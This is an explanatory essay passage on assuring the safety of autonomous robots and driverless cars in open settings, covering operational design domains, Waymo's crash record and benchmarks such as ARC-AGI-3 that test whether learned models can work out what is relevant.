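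Poddey and colleagues reject any plan to prove safety just by driving a very large number of miles. They treat statistics as one kind of evidence, alongside simulation, observation in real traffic and an understanding of how the system works. Statistical methods are less developed for scenario-based testing than for mileage. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes the foundations of such testing as largely under-explored, though the industry increasingly relies on it.

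### Two senses of "reductionism"

Critics often call engineering methods reductionist, but the word has two senses. It can mean simplifying a setting into a finite description, as the robot's team did with its list. It can also mean explaining a whole by its parts considered separately.

Every design relies on a simplified description of its setting, and so does a critic who points out that the team forgot the glass door in an entrance hall. Criticizing a description for leaving something out is valid only against people who treat it as complete, for example by presenting tests drawn from it as proof of safety.

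A system need not be explained part by part. In its essay *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and other industrial systems, criticises methods in which engineers ask, for each component, what happens if it fails. DNV accepts that these methods can be adequate for simple systems, but they miss accidents in which every component works as specified, such as the robot's collision with the door.

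Such an analysis can fail even if the team has listed everything involved. Suppose the robot waits at the kerb until the road is clear. A driver stops to let it cross. The robot detects a vehicle near the crossing and keeps waiting, and an impatient driver behind pulls out to overtake. The list includes the robot, both drivers and the crossing, and nothing has broken, but the way the robot and the drivers respond to one another creates the danger.

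DNV recommends modelling a system's composition, environment, structure and mechanisms together, at several levels of detail. It claims that these four concepts are in principle enough to explain and predict the behaviour of any engineered system. That seems too strong for an open context. A model that covers all four is still a finite description, and it may omit things the system will encounter, such as glass doors. DNV itself says that the framework does not guarantee that engineers will find every hazard.

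The philosophers' objections divide in the same way. Dreyfus objects to entering facts one at a time, which treats the parts separately, and engineers can partly address this by studying interactions. Jaeger and colleagues object to finite description, and engineers can only respond by expecting omissions and preparing for them.

### How to work with an incomplete model

Poddey and colleagues propose a procedure for doing this. The team first lists the unacceptable losses, such as injuring someone, then derives constraints that keep the robot away from states in which they could occur. It does this before choosing a design, as far as it can. One constraint might be that the robot never moves indoors fast enough to hurt anyone in a collision.

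Next, the team writes down the assumptions behind its model and finds evidence for each. One of the robot's assumptions is that anything solid in its path reflects the laser. Once this is written down, someone can ask whether it holds for glass. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study of automated-driving development, identified missing documentation of such assumptions as a major problem. It also found that the developers of individual functions often misinterpreted or questioned the operating context that others had defined for them.

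The team then builds a monitor for each assumption, to detect when it stops holding. A monitor should not share the limitations of the model it checks. A pressure switch on the front bumper would be a better monitor than a second laser scanner, whose light would also pass through the door. If the switch closes while the scanner reports empty space, the assumption is false. The switch would also detect an obstacle the scanner missed because of a fault, or because the obstacle was a clear plastic screen, so the engineers don't need to have thought of glass. The constraints need monitors too, such as an independent check on speed.

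Each monitor needs a response. In recovery, the robot returns to normal operation, perhaps by backing away and finding another entrance. In degradation, it gives up some of its function to prevent serious harm, for example by stopping and calling an operator. These additions bring new assumptions, such as that the operator will answer, so the team keeps revising the whole description until no more turn up. If the team cannot make a convincing case at one level of the design, it goes back to an earlier one.

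Validation continues after release. When a robot bumps into a glass door, the engineers should find out before a collision does worse damage than a scratch, so that they can correct the model and then every robot in the fleet. This requires detailed records, because engineers can't tell from an entry of "low-speed contact" alone that the robot hit glass. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines which cautious claims a company can still justify when its operating logs are too coarse.

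Poddey and colleagues describe the assumptions and constraints as a double barrier. If all the assumptions are true, the robot is safe as designed. If some are false, the constraints should still prevent serious harm. In the example, a robot moving slowly enough will bump into the glass without hurting anyone, even though its model is wrong. But the same engineers write both barriers, so they may overlook the same thing in both. They might, for instance, set the indoor speed limit for healthy adults and forget about toddlers.

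The procedure cannot guarantee that the team has found all its assumptions. Poddey and colleagues accept that some failures will escape both tests and monitors and be discovered only when they cause serious harm. They also say that tracking so many interlinked pieces of knowledge is well beyond existing tools, and that no accepted theory explains how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one verdict. They present the procedure as a set of algorithms and report no product developed with it. The plan is reasonable, but it does not yet show that incomplete models can be made safe enough.

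### Kinds of uncertainty

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, identify three sources of assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about a safety argument, including whether it will hold over time. The environment is complex and unpredictable. Observations of it are imperfect because sensors have noise and blind spots. The technical system adds uncertainty through its own complexity, especially if it includes a trained model.

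They also use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to distinguish doubts that statistics can measure from those it cannot. The lowest level is chance variation in the world. The second is doubt about a measured probability, which a confidence interval can express. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete enough to support the conclusion, and the fourth whether anyone understands the underlying structure well enough to know what evidence to collect.

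The robot's 5,000 successful runs show why the levels matter. If they were independent random draws from its future work, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence that it hits something on fewer than about one run in 1,700. This calculation addresses the two lower levels, but it does not reveal the missing glass doors, which are a problem at the upper two.

Even for conditions on the list, a failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a robot fails once in 10,000 deliveries on dry pavements and once in 100 on wet leaves. If 5 per cent of its test deliveries are on wet leaves, it fails about 6 times in 10,000. If 30 per cent of its real autumn deliveries are on wet leaves, the same robot fails about 31 times in 10,000. Burton and Herd argue that nobody can know this mix of conditions exactly for a task like automated driving, so every measured failure rate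 is an approximation that rests partly on judgment.

One suggestion from Burton and Herd is to change what the system has to know. Engineers cannot fully define a pedestrian, so a detector trained to find pedestrians may miss a man carrying a wardrobe. If the detector must instead find every obstacle, human or not, the missing definition matters less. Burton and Herd are more cautious about detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. These could serve as monitors, but showing that they work requires a precise account of which inputs count as familiar, which the team also lacks. They conclude that a convincing safety argument may need stricter limits on where the system operates, which the company can adjust as evidence comes in.

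### Conventional and learned systems

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), a group that includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and the German railways, attribute much of this difficulty to the open context rather than to machine learning. They are replying to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the standard engineering process that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. They argue that any automated vehicle on a public road needs a careful account of the conditions it will meet, whether its software follows written rules or learned from data.

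In an example Nolte and colleagues made up to illustrate their method, an automated car approaches a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification covers pedestrians and parked cars but not hidden areas that may have pedestrians in them. The car keeps to its lane at a speed that leaves too little room to stop. A programmer who worked from this specification could leave out the hidden pedestrian, and so could a team that used it to choose and label training data. Both would have to repair the specification, and the team with the learned system would then also have to add labelled examples of hidden areas to its data. Because the example is invented, it shows that programmed and learned systems can share a cause of failure, but not how often they do.

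Nolte and colleagues accept that learned systems bring other problems. A large network has too many interacting parameters for anyone to follow, a slight change in its input can greatly change its output, and engineers have to show that its data are adequate. These problems make it harder to write down the system's assumptions. In a robot that follows rules, an engineer might find a line of code that treats a missing reflection as free space, and ask when that would be wrong. A trained network may have picked up the same assumption without anyone writing it down. However, recordings of real streets may contain glass doors that nobody thought to list, so training on them might reduce some omissions. Nolte and colleagues' argument allows for this, but it shows that replacing rules with learning does not by itself make the description complete.

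### Bridges and aircraft

An incomplete description does not by itself make a machine too dangerous to use. People trust bridges and aircraft every day, although no description of either is complete.

Aircraft engineers have been misled by tests built on their own assumptions. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes the tests that had made this seem impossible. Boeing expected the largest ruptures to come from broken engine blades, so it drove two blades into a pressurized section, and the damage stayed within the design limit. It also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for an aircraft's life, without major cracks. But that fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen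 years old, imperfectly bonded and had flown in warm, salty air. Boeing's tests left out these conditions, much as the robot's tests left out glass. Small cracks between the aircraft's rivets joined into one too long for the safety features to stop.

Downer, a sociologist of technology, agrees with the objection that incomplete models are normal, and he explains why flying is safe anyway. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he argues that tests and calculations could never have made airliners as reliable as they are. Manufacturers spent decades investigating failures and near misses. They also kept to a stable basic design, often delaying or giving up attractive innovations, so that lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next.

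A changing context makes that kind of learning harder. Aluminium and salt water react now as they did in 1988, but the traffic on a city pavement may be different in five years, and people change how they behave around robots as they get used to them. Complexity is a further difficulty, because a small change in the surroundings or the software can affect behaviour in ways nobody traced in advance. Complexity also leaves fewer general safety margins. A bridge designer can add steel to help against many unforeseen loads. A low speed gives the robot similar protection in collisions, but no single margin covers all its decisions. For example, stopping is usually harmless in an entrance hall but may be disastrous on a tram line.

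These differences are a matter of degree and depend on the setting. A robot that carries parcels along one corridor may be closer to a bridge than to a car in city traffic. Its makers can learn from experience, as the aircraft industry did, if the robot and its surroundings change slowly enough for past failures to help predict future ones.

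## The case for confining systems to stable domains

The makers of the delivery robot cannot describe a whole city, but they can limit where the robot goes, perhaps to one hospital corridor or to the pavements of a quiet estate in dry weather. People who favour this approach hold that safety requires a domain whose regularities have held up in tests, and a safe response, such as stopping, for when the robot reaches the edge of that domain. They don't think it requires a full description of the world.

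Those who favor confining systems to stable domains can accept the completeness claim. They can even accept that no machine will ever work out what matters in every situation, because they don't ask a machine to do that. Even Dreyfus accepted that rules can work in a micro-world.

### Where regularities come from

In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues that regular behaviour is rarer than physics textbooks suggest. She thinks it usually comes from a "nomological machine", an arrangement whose parts and surroundings are stable enough to produce the same lawlike behaviour each time it runs. Something usually shields the machine from interference. The planets circling the sun form a natural one, but people have to build most of the others.

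Cartwright borrows an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind carries a banknote across a square in Vienna. Nobody has a model that predicts where the banknote will land. Physicists can predict the fall of a heavy ball in a closed room very well, because gravity is almost the only thing that affects it. Cartwright doubts that the laws of mechanics cover the banknote at all, while most physicists would say they do but the calculation is too hard. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because they cannot predict the landing place either way.

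Cartwright's view is useful to a robot's makers because it treats a regularity as evidence about the arrangement that produced it. A hospital corridor with a level floor, automatic doors and staff who know the robot is a fairly good arrangement for delivering parcels, or what Cartwright calls a nomological machine. If the hospital replaces the automatic doors with heavy manual ones, last year's successful runs are no longer good evidence about next year's. Walling off a railway track simplifies the world around the train, so there is less to ignore than there is for the cook in Savage's omelette example, who keeps the problem small by ignoring most of the world.

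The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives similar advice, based on how well different methods predict. His stable-world principle, in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Chess meets these conditions, but the spread of influenza does not. In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The program missed the 2009 swine flu, which spread outside the usual season. Google's engineers made the program more complex, and it then overestimated flu for long periods. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that repeating the latest official figure would have worked better.

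The principle is a generalization from cases like these. It doesn't imply that complex algorithms always fail in unstable situations, and it helps an engineer only if she can tell whether a situation is stable before the algorithm fails in it. Gigerenzer adds that people can improve an algorithm's performance by making its surroundings more stable and human behaviour more predictable.

### Writing the domain down

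Engineers usually write the limits down as an operational design domain, a term from SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the standard's definition of the term, which covers the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including weather, place, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without supervision inside such a domain, while a Level 5 vehicle, which does not exist, would have no such limits.

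J3016 also defines the safe response when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, which is to come to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 vehicle has to do this without a person ready to take over. The delivery robot can stop safely on the kerb but not halfway across the road, so it should check that it can finish the crossing before it sets off.

ISO 34503 gives companies a common way to describe a domain. It sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The current editions of J3016 (April 2021) and ISO 34503 (2023) both cover road vehicles, but the robot's makers could borrow the method.

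Someone still has to choose which conditions to list. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from possible hazards. In their example, a car that parks itself after the driver gets out could hit a pedestrian who was hidden from view. They trace this hazard back to the events that could cause it, then to the conditions that make those events more likely, such as fog, low light or a wet surface. They then set numerical thresholds, so that rain counts as moderate from 0.25 centimetres an hour and heavy from 0.77. They also run simulations and use the failures to adjust the limits. The procedure gives a reason for each condition on the list, which Savage could not do for small worlds in general. However, it can only find conditions that lead to a hazard someone has thought of.

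A third standard, ISO 21448 (current edition 2022), covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as the robot's collision with the glass door. The standard divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers are to shrink the two hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can fix a known hazard, such as wet leaves, but they first have to find an unknown one through testing or analysis.

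Unlike analysis, confinement also removes hazards that nobody has discovered. If the team had kept its robot out of buildings, the robot would have avoided the entrance halls with glass doors even if nobody had thought about glass. But confinement only protects against hazards outside the permitted domain, so an outdoor robot may still meet a bus shelter with glass walls.

Nolte and colleagues want a company to be ready to ground its fleet until it has fixed any severe hazard discovered after release.

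### The sum behind the guarantee

The case for confinement comes down to a sum with two terms:

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) × P(inside) + P(harm | outside) × P(outside)

The robot's overall risk is the risk from trips that stay inside the domain plus the risk from trips that leave it, either because the robot strays or because conditions change around it. Suppose the robot harms someone on 1 in 100 million trips inside the domain and 1 in 1,000 outside it, and that 1 trip in 10,000 goes outside. Trips inside then add a risk of about 1 in 100 million, while trips outside add 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which is ten times as large. In total, the robot harms someone about once in 9 million trips.

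Making the robot ten times safer inside its domain reduces the total risk by only about 8 per cent, while halving the number of trips outside reduces it by about 45 per cent. The total falls even further if the robot detects 99 of every 100 exits and stops without hurting anyone. The risk from exits then drops to 1 in a billion, and the total is close to the risk inside the domain alone. These numbers are invented, but rare exits can account for most of the risk for any system that is very safe inside its domain and much less safe outside.

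The company also has to decide what counts as inside before it looks at the results. If it reclassifies every trip that ended badly as outside, the inside term will be zero by definition and the guarantee will be worthless.

### What a clean test record can establish

The inside term is the one that testing can measure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which is about 5 per cent when np = 3. So after n trials with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the robot's 5,000 runs without a failure, that bound is about 1 in 1,700.

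Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives a much shorter distance, about 3.9 million miles.

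The robot's makers would need about 300 million clean trips to establish the figure of 1 in 100 million inside its domain. A thousand robots making fifty trips a day each would take more than sixteen years to complete them. The outside figure of 1 in 1,000 would need only 3,000 clean trips. The main difficulty there would be drawing those trips fairly from everything outside the domain, which nobody can list.

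All these bounds assume that future trips resemble past ones, including in their mix of conditions, as the robot's trouble with wet leaves showed. As a remedy, Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes stating in the domain description how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, and drawing test cases in those proportions. He works this out for self-driving trains.

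A railway can come close to meeting that demand, because its track and signals are fixed and it keeps records of its weather. For a whole city, the same demand faces Poddey and colleagues' objection to proof by mileage, which is that one must already know which differences matter. Confinement reduces how much the future can differ from the past, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't make it true. Every change to the robot's software also raises the question of how much the old trips still count.

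Some limits also provide safety that engineers can establish without extensive test driving. If a mechanical governor holds the robot to walking pace, they don't need data from 300 million trips to know that it won't hit anyone at 50 kilometres an hour.

### Metros and caged robots

The approach has worked for decades where the shielding is physical. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, with doors along the platform edge that keep passengers off the track. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985, uses sensors instead, which stop the train if something falls onto the track. In factories, fences keep people away from industrial robots, and opening the gate cuts the power. Accidents still happen, typically when someone goes inside to clear a jam or make a repair.

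These cases support the approach in its strictest form, but city streets are not closed off the way a rail line with platform doors is. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, provides the best evidence on whether a looser domain is enough. Its cars are limited in where they can drive, but they share the road with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

### Waymo's crash record

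The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites for its method is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company. They found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, with a 95 per cent interval from 87 to 99 per cent. For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the interval was wider, from 39 to 99 per cent, because such crashes are rare. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that two further Waymo papers, on how time and location affect crash risk, have since passed peer review.

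Waymo updates its own figures with the same method. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Compared with the benchmark, it reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. The first figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected. With so few crashes, chance alone gives that reduction an uncertainty interval of roughly 85 to 99 per cent, even if the benchmark is exact.

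The most detailed outside check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. It is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of the three researchers had earlier worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such studies. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes to the police. To make the crash counts comparable, the researchers read 977 incident reports from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

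That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). Their rate of injury crashes, based on 14 crashes, was 0.19 times the human rate (interval 0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes.

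Waymo and IIHS agree on the direction, but their figures differ a good deal. Both sets below are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | IIHS: Waymo cars | IIHS: human drivers | Waymo: its cars | Waymo: human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
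| All cities studied | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's safety benefit in San Francisco doesn't depend on its choice of human benchmark, but the size of the benefit does. Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the IIHS figure. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the dense, crash-prone streets where its cars do most of their driving. IIHS does neither, and its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's count for its own cars is also higher, because it includes any alleged injury. A deliberately harsh comparison of that higher count with the lower IIHS figure for people still gives 0.67 for Waymo and 1.49 for people, or 55 per cent fewer injury crashes. This is only a rough check because the periods differ.

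Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study, carried out by Waymo with the reinsurer Swiss Re, of Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

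Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 IIHS crashes were empty. Jang (2026) measured this effect across all companies in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that compares the mix of crashes, not their rate. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap, which is a real benefit but not evidence of better driving.

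Jang also found that a language model recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model read reports written by the companies themselves, which is a reason for caution about any study based on such reports. People may read more critically than the model did, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of reports, many of them partly redacted.

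Limiting how the car itself drives would not prevent most of the remaining crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference. In Cartwright's terms, a public street is not fully shielded, because other drivers can still interfere.

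Waymo's total distance is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle whether its death rate is lower, because their figure assumes a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. The Waymo was not at fault, but human crash statistics also include such cases. After one fatal crash, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n. For 271.3 million miles, that is about 1.7 per 100 million, which is above the national average.

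Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

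It is harder to say how much of the credit should go to the domain, because nobody has tested the same cars without its limits. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars stayed off motorways, and only 2 of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also cautioned that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. But IIHS removed motorways from the human figures as well, and human drivers in the same cities had similar weather, so the limits can't have produced the whole difference. The results suggest that a capable driving system did well inside a domain its makers had chosen to suit it.

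### What confinement costs

Confining a system to a stable domain makes it less useful. Suppose 15 per cent of the robot's deliveries would take place in rain, 30 per cent after dark, and 20 per cent on routes without dropped kerbs, and that these conditions are independent of one another. Each limit sounds modest by itself, but if the company rules out all three conditions, it keeps only 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 of its deliveries, which is less than half.

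If van drivers deliver the other parcels on wet nights while the robot works on dry afternoons, the robot's safety record will look better than its effect on the city's accidents. Shielding can also burden people who never ordered a parcel. Platform doors cause little inconvenience, but a fence along a street makes the street harder to cross. Gigerenzer's advice to make human behaviour more predictable would require pedestrians to change their habits to suit the robot.

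Companies therefore have a strong reason to widen the domain. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and the company added three more cities in that time. CBT News reports that it has kept entering new markets despite a string of recalls and federal scrutiny. The method recommends some widening, if a company tests each new condition before adding it. But a company can quickly change its domain description, and the new conditions then count as part of the domain even though the evidence was gathered under other conditions. Insurers have to set prices in the meantime, so they must decide how far claims from the old domain apply to the new one.

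Evidence about how safe driverless cars are in a new city accumulates slowly, as Waymo's record in Austin shows. By the end of 2024 its cars had driven about 555,000 driverless miles there and had two crashes, about as many as human drivers would have had, but that was far too little driving to draw conclusions from. By June 2026 they had driven 21 million miles in the city, and their injury crash rate was 84 per cent below the benchmark. The expansion seems to have turned out well, but the people of Austin were sharing the road with the cars while the company collected the evidence. Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities behind its figures gets much snow, so if it expanded to Minneapolis, it would have driven hundreds of millions of miles but have hardly any experience of snowy roads.

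## Whether learned models can work out what is relevant

A company would have less reason to keep its robot inside a stable domain if the robot could work out for itself which features of a new street matter. If Dreyfus was right, nobody can write rules for working this out, but his regress argument doesn't apply to learned models.

Critics who rely on the regress can therefore welcome a learned model's success. Jaeger and colleagues, however, deny that any algorithm can frame a situation, so each time a model seems to do it, they have to show that somebody had already framed the problem or that the model only mimics the ability. A learned model's success doesn't refute McCarthy, who claimed only that explicit statements could be enough, but it does count against Lenat's view that a machine cannot do without them. Logicists can still ask whether such a model holds the same propositions in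 another form.

A test can help settle this dispute only if the system has to work out what is relevant. Many tests that look open are small worlds whose designers have hidden the rules from the system. The designers still know every possible state and option, and nothing else can affect the result.

### Winograd schemas

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces one early test to Hector Levesque, the co-author of Brachman's textbook, who proposed it in 2011. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had supplied the best-known example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle which reading is right, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests, and nothing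 in the sentence indicates which fact is needed.

Guessing gets half the answers right on Winograd schemas. The first system to beat guessing scored 57.1 per cent on the original 285 examples in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later the language model RoBERTa, with extra training for the task, scored 90.1 per cent, about the same as people.

Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. Kocijan and his co-authors, who include Davis and Marcus, wrote only that the sentences "seem to require" it. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares the Winograd test with Turing's, because a system can exploit weaknesses in either without having the intelligence the test was meant to detect. In the sentence "The robot could not catch the sports car because it was too fast", a model can choose the car as the referent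 of "it" because "fast" often appears near "sports car". If "slow" replaced "fast", the same kind of association would point to the robot.

Even without such shortcuts, a Winograd schema is a small world, because its author supplies two candidates, guarantees that exactly one is right and leaves out everything else. The result still counted against Lenat's plan for Cyc, since nobody had entered any facts about permits into RoBERTa.

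### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a much harder test of the same general kind. It is a set of simple video games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. The player has to discover what these controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so knowing them doesn't help. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to check that players couldn't win the later levels by luck. People with no training solved every game.

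A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is calculated by dividing the human's action count by the model's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets 25 per cent for that level, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that a model solved 60 per cent of the games.

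When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent. The highest score The Decoder reported was 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one set-up and 99.9 per cent on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two September figures differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score at its low reasoning setting from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent. OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two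 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent when the model could keep its reasoning.

The Standard figure is better for comparing models, but it comes from a model that forgets most of its thinking after every move, which is an odd handicap when testing whether it can work out what matters. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the test, sensibly accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out software built for the test. With a handmade harness, the older Claude Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't, because they had worked out what was relevant for the model and their work did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

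Astra's notes are more interesting than its score. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the time, its position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces. In McCarthy's terms, the last three are fluents. Designers had to decide that the delivery robot should track whether it was carrying something, but nobody told Astra what to track in this game. When researchers let it run its own code in a maze game, it wrote a program for finding its way and added others for combat and for moving guards. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened, which is close to an assumption monitor.

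This weakens an argument, shared by the Dreyfus brothers and Roli and colleagues, that a designer must always judge what is relevant first. Astra chose the variables itself, although the designers built the games. ARC Prize found that, with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not just trying everything.

Still, ARC-AGI-3 is a small world with hidden rules. The designers put everything that matters into the game, and nothing changes until the player acts. Like chess, it is a small world even though it has far too many possible states to search. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals as "closed-ended" and says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Jaeger and colleagues could accept every score and still argue that the foundation had already reduced the world to a grid.

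The games may also not have been entirely new to the models. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the results, millions of times. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt didn't include the colours.

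Something similar may have happened with the new games, whose format was public before Opus 5 came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Those results predate Astra, so we can't use them to judge how much of its success has the same explanation.

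### Robots in homes they have not seen

A private home is closer to an open context, because nobody has listed what is in it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It didn't always succeed at the first attempt, but after training on about a hundred homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on that home.

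This is better evidence than a game provides that training can transfer to places nobody described in advance. It is less clear how much framing was involved. An instruction to put the dishes in the sink already specifies most of what is relevant, and a new kitchen is mainly a new arrangement of familiar things. If 95 visits in 100 involve nothing unusual, a robot that handles all of those and fails the other five will score 95 per cent, and its owners will think it copes well with new homes. To measure framing, the testers would have to report separately on the visits where something unexpected mattered, such as a hamster in the laundry basket.

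For comparison, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a 96 per cent success rate at sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. A production line is the kind of shielded arrangement Cartwright had in mind, so the figure measures competence in a stable domain. It also helps show how demanding a home is, because a robot that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete a ten-step chore about two times in three.

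Better reasoning can't prevent some of a robot's failures in a new building. Suppose two situations produce exactly the same input but call for opposite responses, and each comes up half the time. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, proves that no amount of further computation can then make a system right more than half the time on average. The delivery robot's glass door is such a case, so a cleverer model won't help, but another kind of sensor will.

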